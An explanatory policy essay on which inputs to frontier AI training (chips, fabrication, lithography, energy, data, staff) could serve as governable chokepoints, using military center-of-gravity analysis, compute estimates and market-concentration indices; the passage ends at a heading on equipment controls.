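# Governable chokepoints in the supply of compute for frontier AI

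## What a frontier training run needs

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek train these systems on very large amounts of text, which takes a very large amount of arithmetic, or "compute", on processors built for the purpose. A small number of firms in the United States, Europe and East Asia design the chips, build the machines that print them and run the factories. The finished processors are linked together in data centers. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and it has rewritten the rules several times since, on the theory that whoever controls the chips has some control over AI. How far that is true depends on what a developer needs for a training run and how easily it could get the same thing from someone else.

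### From text to a working model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. The parameters start out random. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

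A pre-trained model can continue any passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers go on to post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or coding and the algorithm rewards the attempts that succeed. This stage used to take almost no compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training, though the second figure seems to leave out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model whose reasoning the company copied into V3 at this stage. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, cites a figure from the 2025 release of Grok 4, for which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3.

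A training run produces a file containing the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about 670 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with the training run, but a popular service produces so many answers that inference also requires large numbers of chips. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, making it an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it without asking DeepSeek.

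No single chip could finish a frontier training run in a useful time, so developers split the model and the data across thousands of them. The chips must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave expensive processors idle. DeepSeek used a small cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market, and its engineers put much of their effort into overlapping communication with computation so that the chips spent less time waiting. Frontier work already required tens of thousands of AI chips in 2023, and the number was growing, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

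### One chip, from design to power supply

Nvidia, the American company whose designs account for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, has other companies make its chips. Its engineers write an abstract description of the circuit, then use design software to turn it into a physical layout and simulate how that will behave. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists Cadence and Synopsys, both American, as the main suppliers of that software. The design process takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It also ties the design to a particular factory process, because the engineers work from a kit in which the manufacturer describes its own process.

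The factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. The largest wafer makers are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese. The factory also needs photomasks, which are like stencils for each layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern in ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chemicals develop the coating and etch away the material it no longer protects, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Each of the hundreds of steps treats the whole wafer, so trillions of transistors form together. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips.

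A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it drew its data from ordinary memory, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips wired vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung, of South Korea, and Micron, of the United States, make nearly all of it and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then mounts the wafer's working processors beside the memory stacks on another piece of silicon that connects them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public data on AI models and hardware, estimates that the processor is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. If a government stopped fabrication, deliveries would therefore change little for months.

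Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, both American, mount the packaged chips on boards and the boards in servers, which go into racks in a data center. The largest known data center, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The final requirement is electricity. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. No firm or country stands out as a supplier of power, since it can come from a local utility or on-site generators. The data center that trained Grok 4 seems to have run mostly on mobile gas turbines.

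China has a partly separate supply chain. After American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the company had its Ascend chips made elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### How much arithmetic, and how many chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For pre-training, a simple rule comes close:

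training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule leaves out some computation, mainly comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

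DeepSeek-V3 is a 2024 model and well behind the frontier now, but it makes a good worked example because its developer published the numbers. Each token passes through only part of the network, 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, and only those active parameters count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute eighteenfold. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with the hardware figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, it comes to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. This rate is plausible, and it would let 2,048 chips finish the run in 54 days.

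The same calculation can be applied to V4-Pro, a newer open-weight model that DeepSeek released in 2026. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the figure for V3. This is just below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. About two trillion more tokens would bring the estimate to that level, and it excludes post-training.

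The best public figure for the largest training runs is Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would have a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and would need about 145 days for a run of that size.

Most of the uncertainty in that answer comes from the rate per chip. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the example assumes that it achieves 40% of that, a ratio that Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* calls utilization. The example also assumes that the cluster never stops for repairs and that reinforcement learning keeps the chips as busy as pre-training does, which is generous, since the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours, or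 about 102 days on 100,000 chips, which implies 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a higher rate than in the example. xAI could have reached that with unusually good utilization or with lower-precision arithmetic, which chips do faster. One of the estimates could also be wrong, since they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. On its assumptions about networking, cooling and typical load, 100,000 H100s draw about 128 megawatts on average.

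Newer figures are scarce. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, more than a year after its release. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs have probably gone undisclosed. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and it says that even the entries its database marks "Confident" may be off by a factor of three. A run five times the size of Grok 4 would take two years on the 100,000 chips of the example, so a developer would instead use half a million chips, or fewer, better ones.

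The final run also uses only part of the compute a developer needs. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* lists research experiments, synthetic data and deployment to users among the other uses. OpenAI appears to have used less compute on the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more in total, including experiments. So the compute for a final run, which the 6 × parameters × tokens rule estimates, can fall while a developer's need for chips rises.

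A single run needs only a small share of the world's AI chips, though. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and 100,000 is half a percent of that number, although a run would need more chips if they were older and weaker. At the example's rate per chip, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to stop a particular run by limiting the supply of new chips would have to account for all the chips already in place.

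### Five inputs, and reasons to want a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with skilled people necessary for all of them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, breaks the physical side down further and lists processors, datasets, specialised labour, electricity and cloud infrastructure. For the question of control it helps to cut along the lines of who holds what, and that gives five candidates:

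- chips, whether a developer buys them or rents them through a cloud provider
- fabrication capacity, meaning the factories together with the machines, memory, packaging and refined materials behind them
- energy, including a site with a grid connection
- data
- personnel, who bring the algorithms with them

Chips and fabrication capacity are separate entries because different companies, under different governments, control them. A developer that already owns its chips can also keep training for years after it loses access to the factories.

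All five matter to a training run, but which of them a lawful authority could govern depends partly on its aim. One aim is to deny compute to a rival. The American controls on China have this purpose, and they cover memory and chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips. Another aim is to monitor training that might be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues discuss having cloud providers and developers report large uses of compute, so that a regulator learns of a big run even if the developer doesn't publicize it. They also consider ways to change the overall pace of AI progress, and schemes that require several parties to consent before a risky run can go ahead, but they warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

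These aims have different requirements. To monitor the input, an authority only needs to be able to see it. To deny the input to one buyer, the authority must be able to block that buyer while others continue to receive it, and the buyer must have no other source. Slowing frontier training as a whole requires restricting developers at home as well as abroad, but even a strict export control does not apply to an American company that trains on American chips in Tennessee.

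## Telling a requirement from a capability, and a chokepoint from a requirement

Military planners have long sorted inputs in much the same way. An army depends on hundreds of things, and a planner who wants to stop it has to work out which ones it cannot fight without, and which of those someone could realistically take away. The American armed forces have a vocabulary for this, much of it from Joe Strange, a professor at the Marine Corps War College. It separates what an organization can do from what it needs to do it. It does not show which of those needs a lawful authority could govern, so the test below also draws on newer work about computing power and market concentration.

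### Strange's four terms

The vocabulary begins with "center of gravity", a phrase from *On War* (1832) by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. By the 1990s American manuals gave it incompatible meanings. The joint manual, which applied to all the services, defined centers of gravity as characteristics, capabilities or locations, which left out armies and leaders. The Marine Corps manual equated a center of gravity with a critical vulnerability, so that a strength became a weakness. The Navy's manual offered a long supply line as a possible example. Strange (1996), in *Centers of Gravity & Critical Vulnerabilities*, proposed four definitions that all the services could share:

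- A center of gravity is a primary source of moral or physical strength, power and resistance, such as an army, a fleet or a leader.
- A critical capability is a primary ability that makes this entity a center of gravity in a given situation.
- A critical requirement is a condition, resource or means that the critical capability needs in order to be fully operative.
- A critical vulnerability is a critical requirement, or a component of one, that is deficient or open to interference with decisive results. The less effort and risk the interference takes, the better.

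A preface to the second edition, dated September 1997, adds that a center of gravity is a noun and a critical capability is a verb. Requirements and vulnerabilities are usually nouns but can also be verbs. The preface also advises planners to be more selective about capabilities, because almost any military unit can see, move, shoot and communicate, and these abilities do not explain why an opponent should worry about one specific unit. Planners should ask what this force can do, in this place, to make the mission fail.

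Strange's example is the raid on Dieppe, a German-held port in France, by British and Canadian troops in August 1942. One German center of gravity was the garrison on the headlands above the main beach. Its critical capability was to direct enfilade fire, meaning fire along the length of the attacking line, onto the men landing there. To do that it required:

- enough warning of the attack
- plenty of ammunition
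- protected firing positions
- a clear view of the beach, with guns already ranged on it
- wire obstacles to hold the attackers in place
- steady troops
- freedom from effective interference by aircraft, naval guns and tanks

The defenders also had to survive and stay focused. Strange counts these as requirements, even though they are verbs, because the attackers did not fear the garrison for its ability to survive. The monograph's older chapters apply this distinction less strictly and list "remain alive" among a national leader's critical capabilities.

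The attacking Canadian division could not gather intelligence across the English Channel or transport itself over, so other organizations did both for it. Strange still counts intelligence and transport as critical requirements. By that reasoning, a developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider requires them as much as one that owns them. He also counts conditions, such as the success of the battalions landing on either flank. He advises planners to write down every requirement they can think of, because a longer list contains more possible vulnerabilities.

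### Doing and using

The grammar rule is not enough to settle hard cases, because "train a model" and "buy chips" are both verb phrases. *Centre of Gravity Analysis* (Samal, 2026) describes a further check proposed by Dale Eikmeier, another writer on military planning. The planner states the objective and the action that would achieve it, then asks whether each candidate performs that action or is used by something else to perform it. A candidate that performs the action can be the center of gravity, while one that is used is a critical requirement. On a railway that exists to move freight, the locomotive moves the freight and uses the tracks, fuel, signals and crew. In the 1991 Gulf War, on this analysis, Iraq's Republican Guard did the fighting and used the supply network and the air defenses.

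Taken literally, the check can give the wrong answer for AI. The chips carry out the arithmetic much as the locomotive pulls the wagons, so a planner might name the cluster as the center of gravity and treat the company as its driver. But in Samal's account, Eikmeier also requires a center of gravity to be an actor with agency, not a passive resource. A locomotive hardly meets that condition, so the analogy is a bit awkward. A cluster trains nothing until an organization decides what to train on it, and the organization can move the work to a different cluster. The developer therefore does the training and uses the chips to do it.

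The services never fully settled their terms. Kornatz (2016), in *The Primacy of COG Planning*, reports that they had by then agreed on a definition of center of gravity, but he considers it too general to be useful. The Navy's planning manual still divided "critical factors" into strengths and weaknesses, while the joint manual divided them into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities. An Air Force document recommended combining four separate methods. Strange and Iron (2004), in *Center of Gravity*, had similarly complained that NATO's definition could cover logistics, road networks or radar systems. They also insisted that a center of gravity exists only in relation to an enemy, which is a poor fit for a civilian company.

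Others wanted to drop the concept. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, suggested that planners instead ask what position they want to reach, which Kornatz regards as another way of stating the objective. Kornatz also objects to the order of steps in Eikmeier's method, because he doesn't see how planners could identify the capability of an actor they have not yet named. This objection makes little difference for frontier AI, because the companies that train the models are well known.

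A smaller disagreement, over what counts as a vulnerability, matters more. Strange says it is the weak requirement itself, or part of it. Kornatz says that if submarines threaten a landing force's supply ships, the vulnerability is the ships' susceptibility to submarine attack, not the ships themselves. His definition is more useful for chips, because Chinese and American developers both require them but only the Chinese developers are exposed to a refused American export licence. Listing "chips" as a vulnerability would hide that difference.

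### A frontier developer in these terms

No published work appears to apply Strange's whole scheme to frontier training, so the assignments in the table below are original and open to dispute. The nearest precedent is Strange's breakdown of a war industry. The industry's capabilities are obtaining materials, transporting them, processing them into weapons and delivering the weapons. The requirements he lists include foreign countries willing to sell, money, skilled labor, machine tools and electricity, most of which would also apply to an AI company.

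Here the center of gravity is the developer, and its critical capability is to train a frontier model in competitive time. The definition needs the time limit because a developer with far fewer chips could in principle complete the same training run, but the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 chips would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 145 days, while the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would need about 19 years at the same rate per chip.

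| Critical requirement | What it contributes | Where a developer gets it | How it could become a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The arithmetic for experiments and the final run | Chip designers, server makers or a cloud provider | A supplier refuses the sale or lease, and no other can fill the order in time |
| Electricity | Power for the chips and their cooling | A utility or on-site generators | The site has chips but no adequate supply |
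| Data | Text for pre-training, tasks and examples for post-training | Public sources, licences, paid experts, other models | A court, owner or publisher blocks access to material with no good replacement |
| Staff | The algorithms, the code and the running of the cluster | Other developers, universities, immigration | Key people leave, or a government refuses visas |
| Capital | Payment for everything else before revenue arrives | Investors, a parent company, customers, a state | Funding stops partway through construction |
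| Permits | The right to build a data center and connect it | Local and national authorities | An authority refuses or delays approval |

Several of these are conditions rather than goods that anyone ships, which is consistent with Strange's advice. The algorithms that the table lists under staff can also come from published papers. A requirement can also be a matter of degree. In Strange's example, a government can continue a war while half the public supports it but is in trouble when support is well below that level. Similarly, how many chips a developer needs depends on how good the chips are and how efficiently its algorithms use them.

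Samal warns that planning staffs can make long lists of "critical" items without identifying the essential ones. The table is open to the same criticism because it lists permits beside chips without showing which a developer could more easily get elsewhere.

The levels also nest, so AI chips are a requirement for the developer but an output for Nvidia. If Nvidia is the center of gravity, the critical capability is supplying AI chips in volume, and its requirements include TSMC's factories. For TSMC, the capability is fabricating advanced processors, which requires ASML's EUV machines. Kornatz describes military objectives nesting in the same way, because the tasks each headquarters sets become the objectives of the level below. Strange accepts that American industry in the Second World War could be called either a requirement of the fleets and armies or a center of gravity in its own right.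 He prefers the second label because of its strategic importance, but calls the difference a matter of perspective.

The level of the supply chain at which an authority intervenes affects how quickly and precisely it can restrict a developer. A developer that is refused a shipment of chips feels the loss when it tries to fill its next data center. A halt in fabrication would affect it months later. If ASML withheld a new EUV machine, TSMC could keep printing chips with its existing machines. The withheld machine could have printed phone processors as well as AI chips, for many customers, so an authority that wanted to stop one AI developer would affect many other companies.

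### The other "critical capability"

AI companies use almost the same phrase for something else. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, identifies levels of capability in the models themselves. The company calls the most serious of these Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says they mark the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance and mitigation. One level, for harmful manipulation, covers models that could change people's beliefs and behavior at scale in high-stakes settings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

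Other developers have similar thresholds under different names. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common component. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses "critical capabilities" to mean model abilities that would make a critical difference to someone trying to cause harm. Its worked example is a model that helps an insider move between computers on the network of a power plant or similar facility.

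In Strange's sense, a capability is a company's ability to train models, whereas in the safety frameworks it is something dangerous that a finished model can do. A developer could lose access to new chips, and with it the ability to train at the frontier, while still holding a model with dangerous abilities. Safety frameworks deal with that existing model, while controls on inputs can only affect what the developer trains next.

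### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Strange's scheme has no equivalent to these properties, because a planner who intends to bomb a supply depot does not need to count accurately what the depot issues to each customer.

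Compute is detectable because it takes up space and uses power. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters of tens of thousands of chips, drawing dozens of megawatts, in buildings that could cover several football fields. The largest clusters are now much bigger, which should make them easier to find. A satellite image can show the building, but not whether the machines inside are training a frontier model, answering users' questions or doing ordinary cloud work. The operator would have to report that, which raises privacy concerns. A developer might also put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although Sastry and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

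Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everybody else. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because copying them costs almost nothing and deleting the original does not affect the copies. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A company can keep unpublished data and algorithms secret, but hackers may steal them.

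Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Those two numbers, together with the length of a training run, set an upper limit on the compute it used. No comparable measure exists for researchers, and citation counts are a poor guide to how much one would contribute. Sastry and colleagues also point out that civil liberties rightly restrict what a government may do to track or direct researchers.

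The fourth property, concentration, comes from the supply chain described above. High barriers to entry make it hard to increase supply quickly. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and gives no other input a "high" on any. Data gets "low" for detectability and concentration, and "medium" for the other two. Algorithms get "low" for detectability and excludability. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but changing any single rating by one level would not close the gap between compute and the other inputs.

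These properties do not all belong to the same object, however. A data center is easy to detect because of its size and power draw. Whoever possesses the chips can exclude others from using them. Much of the concentration is earlier in the supply chain, in factories and lithography. The word "compute" covers all of these, but a government with authority over one may have little over the others. Hosting ASML does not let the Netherlands see inside a data center in Memphis, for example. This is a good reason to examine each input separately.

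Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute, and they map fairly well onto different properties:

- Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Besides reports from developers and cloud providers, the paper considers an international registry of AI chips and ways to monitor workloads without exposing private information. These depend on detecting and counting.
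- Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. A government could direct compute toward beneficial research, spread it across more countries or pool it in a joint international project. This takes the ability to supply some users and not others.
- Enforcement means making developers comply with rules. The ideas include physical limits on the links between chips, so that nobody can join too many together, and hardware that someone could disable remotely. Here exclusion has to work even against a user who already has the chips.

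Some of the proposals were in trials by 2024, while others still needed basic research. The many authors disagreed about which would be desirable at all.

### Measuring concentration

"Very few suppliers" is a vague standard, and economists have a more exact one in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. To calculate it, take each supplier's share of the market, square it and add up the results:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

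Each s is a share written as a fraction. If shares are written in percent instead, the index is the sum of their squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

TSMC has about 90% of the advanced packaging market, which contributes 90² = 8,100 to the index. The other 10% would add 10² = 100 if a single rival held all of it, and almost nothing if dozens of small firms shared it, so the index is between 8,100 and 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging.

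Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by an economist at the State University of New York, puts much of the AI supply chain on this scale. The main figures for firms, as of July 2026, are these:

| Market | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
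| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu describes this as a gradient, with modest concentration near the finished model, where most public debate about competition takes place, and severe concentration further back in the supply chain. Regulators can review mergers between domestic model developers or cloud companies, but they cannot create a second lithography firm by order. Akimitsu expects governments to contest the most concentrated steps with export controls and industrial policy instead. A sole supplier can also stop production by withholding an input that makes up a negligible part of the final cost.

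The broad pattern is believable, but the numbers should be read with some caution. This is one person's working paper, and many of the shares come from market trackers, which publish estimates, not audited counts. The packaging score relies on a single share from one of them, TrendForce. If TSMC's share were actually 80%, the leading term would drop from 8,100 to 6,400. The figure for models comes from one day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, so it excludes people who go directly to a developer's own product. For cloud infrastructure, the paper uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, and the three largest providers' 63% includes plenty of work unrelated to AI.

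The choice of unit matters even more. Counting frontier models by the organization that released them gives an index of about 490 for 2025. When they are counted by country, China's 48% of releases and the United States' 41% alone bring the index to about 4,000. A competition lawyer would care about the figure for organizations, and a diplomat about the one for countries. Akimitsu also measures minerals by country and most chipmaking steps by firm, so a high score for a mineral and a high score for packaging describe different kinds of control. Concentration also doesn't rise at every step up the chain. Copper mining, far upstream, scores 1,206, about the same as the use of frontier models.

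### From concentration to control

A high index shows that an input has few suppliers, but it does not show that anyone could use this concentration to govern training. For example, Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "high" for concentration but "low" for detectability and quantifiability. Few organizations can produce a frontier model, yet once its parameters leak, a regulator would have trouble finding the copies, let alone counting them.

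The index also does not measure how long a buyer would need to develop an alternative. Two markets can have the same score even if this would take months in one and a decade in the other. Akimitsu acknowledges that a large share need not bring market power where new firms can enter easily. Nor does the index measure whether a restriction would affect only AI. Five firms make about 90% of silicon wafers, but chipmakers use wafers for cars and phones as well as AI, and a blank wafer does not reveal its eventual use. Cutting off a chip factory's wafers would harm everyone who buys from that factory. The index also leaves out which government has legal power over the supplier and whether that government wants to use it, although a monopoly in an uncooperative country gives leverage only to that country.

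Low concentration can also mislead, by making a chokepoint easy to miss. A country may have many electricity suppliers, but one office may decide whether a developer can build at a particular site. A chokepoint depends on how few bodies control access for the user in question, which national market share may not capture.

Six questions follow, which apply to each input in turn:

1. Is the input necessary to train a frontier model in competitive time?
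2. Does the developer lack a substitute that it could obtain soon enough, including by redesigning its work to need less?
3. Do a small number of suppliers or gatekeepers control access?
4. Can an outsider count the input and find out who has it?
5. Can a supplier or authority deny it to one user without denying it to everyone?
6. Does a lawful authority have power over the suppliers, the users or the site, and is it willing to act?

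Any necessary input is a critical requirement. It is a chokepoint if it also has few suppliers and no timely substitute. A chokepoint is governable only if an authority can observe the input, reach it and refuse it selectively. Strange's "critical vulnerability" does not require governability. An attacker can exploit a vulnerability by cutting a power line, but an authority that wants to govern training must be able to keep the power on for developers who follow the rules.

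The number of "yes" answers needed depends on the aim. Monitoring requires only an input that the authority can count and has legal power over, while denying compute to a rival requires all six answers to stay "yes" for as long as the denial is meant to last. One of the six is willingness to act, which a government can lose well before a second company builds EUV machines.

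## Lithography machines and leading-edge chip factories

EUV lithography gets the highest possible score on the concentration index because only ASML makes the machines. The Dutch and American governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019, but Chinese factories have continued to make AI chips with an older type of machine. Lithography is therefore a good test of how much control a monopoly gives a government.

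### How the machines print

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use 193 nanometres. The best of them are "immersion" machines, which have a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Engineers estimate the limit with a simple formula:

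smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. It is 1.35 for the best immersion machines and 0.33 for a standard EUV machine. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that limit:

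immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

Factories stay somewhat above both numbers in practice, but the gap between them is why chipmakers wanted EUV.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the whole light path in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a powerful laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, which turn into a plasma that emits at the right wavelength. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it to the mask, which is also a mirror. Further mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer, one small field at a time. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, so the source has to be very bright. ASML's early sources of 125 to 150 watts were too weak for mass production, and the company introduced 250-watt sources only in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao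 Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography market, also worked on EUV and gave up. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML in 2012, and ASML then bought Cymer, the American company that makes its light sources. A new entrant would have to solve the same problems and then find buyers among a handful of companies that already have a supplier. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* quotes a description of each machine as about the size of a bus and costing $150 million. Newer models cost more.

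ASML has sole suppliers of its own. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser that hits the tin. Germany could therefore stop EUV production about as effectively as the Netherlands could, but only for all of ASML's customers at once.

A chip factory also needs machines that deposit thin films, etch patterns and coat wafers with light-sensitive material. Using industry data from around 2021, Lin reports that the Japanese companies Screen and Tokyo Electron had 96% of the market for coating machines. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research had 84% of the market for one main type of etching tool and 91% for one type of deposition tool. In immersion lithography, ASML had 91% and Nikon 9%, a score of about 8,360 on the concentration index, nearly as high as EUV's.

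### Fine lines from older machines

A factory without EUV can print a fine pattern in several passes. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method in its newest process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and worked out the manufacturing steps from microscope images. The fins, thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, are about 32 nanometres apart. An immersion machine cannot print lines that close together in one exposure, because its minimum pitch is about 72 nanometres.

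SMIC appears to start with lines 128 nanometres apart. It coats both sides of each line with a film and removes the original line, which leaves two thinner lines where there was one. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four:

128 → 64 → 32 nanometres

The method needs relatively few exposures, but it adds many deposition and etching steps, as well as extra masks to cut the lines where the design needs gaps. Other layers may take several separate exposures. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* points out that a step with four exposures occupies the lithography machine at least four times as long. Either way, the factory produces fewer wafers from the same equipment, and a fault in any added step can ruin chips. The factory also depends more on etching and deposition tools, where American and Japanese companies are strong.

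Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, a TSMC process several generations old. The chip they tested was much less efficient than those in current phones. An Apple low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, so it overstates the effect of lacking EUV.

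Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder to establish because SMIC does not publish it. Industry insiders put it at about 40% for advanced chips made this way, against a usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. An older estimate, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, was 20%, as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relates. SMIC's process may well have improved, but the chips have also become smaller. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, then

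yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area)

so a small chip is more likely to escape them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C AI chip to two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. A defect rate that gives 20% yield on the larger die would give 38% on the smaller one. The whole apparent gain could therefore come from the design, although nobody has tied the 40% estimate to a particular chip.

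### The factories

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips in volume. In 2025 TSMC took roughly 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and Samsung about 7%. Those shares include old processes, and analysts commonly put TSMC's share of the most advanced ones at around 90%. SMIC ranked third overall in the second quarter of 2026 with 5.4%, according to Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*. The ranking is a poor guide to who could replace TSMC if it stopped production, because it leaves out Intel, which mainly makes chips for its own products.

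TSMC has concentrated its newest production in Taiwan, at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. It has also been building in Arizona, where Intel has a leading-edge plant, and Samsung has been building in Taylor, Texas. Rapidus, a newcomer backed by the Japanese government, is trying to start production in Hokkaido. These projects bring more leading-edge capacity under American or Japanese law, but they all need ASML's machines.

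### Controls on equipment since 2019

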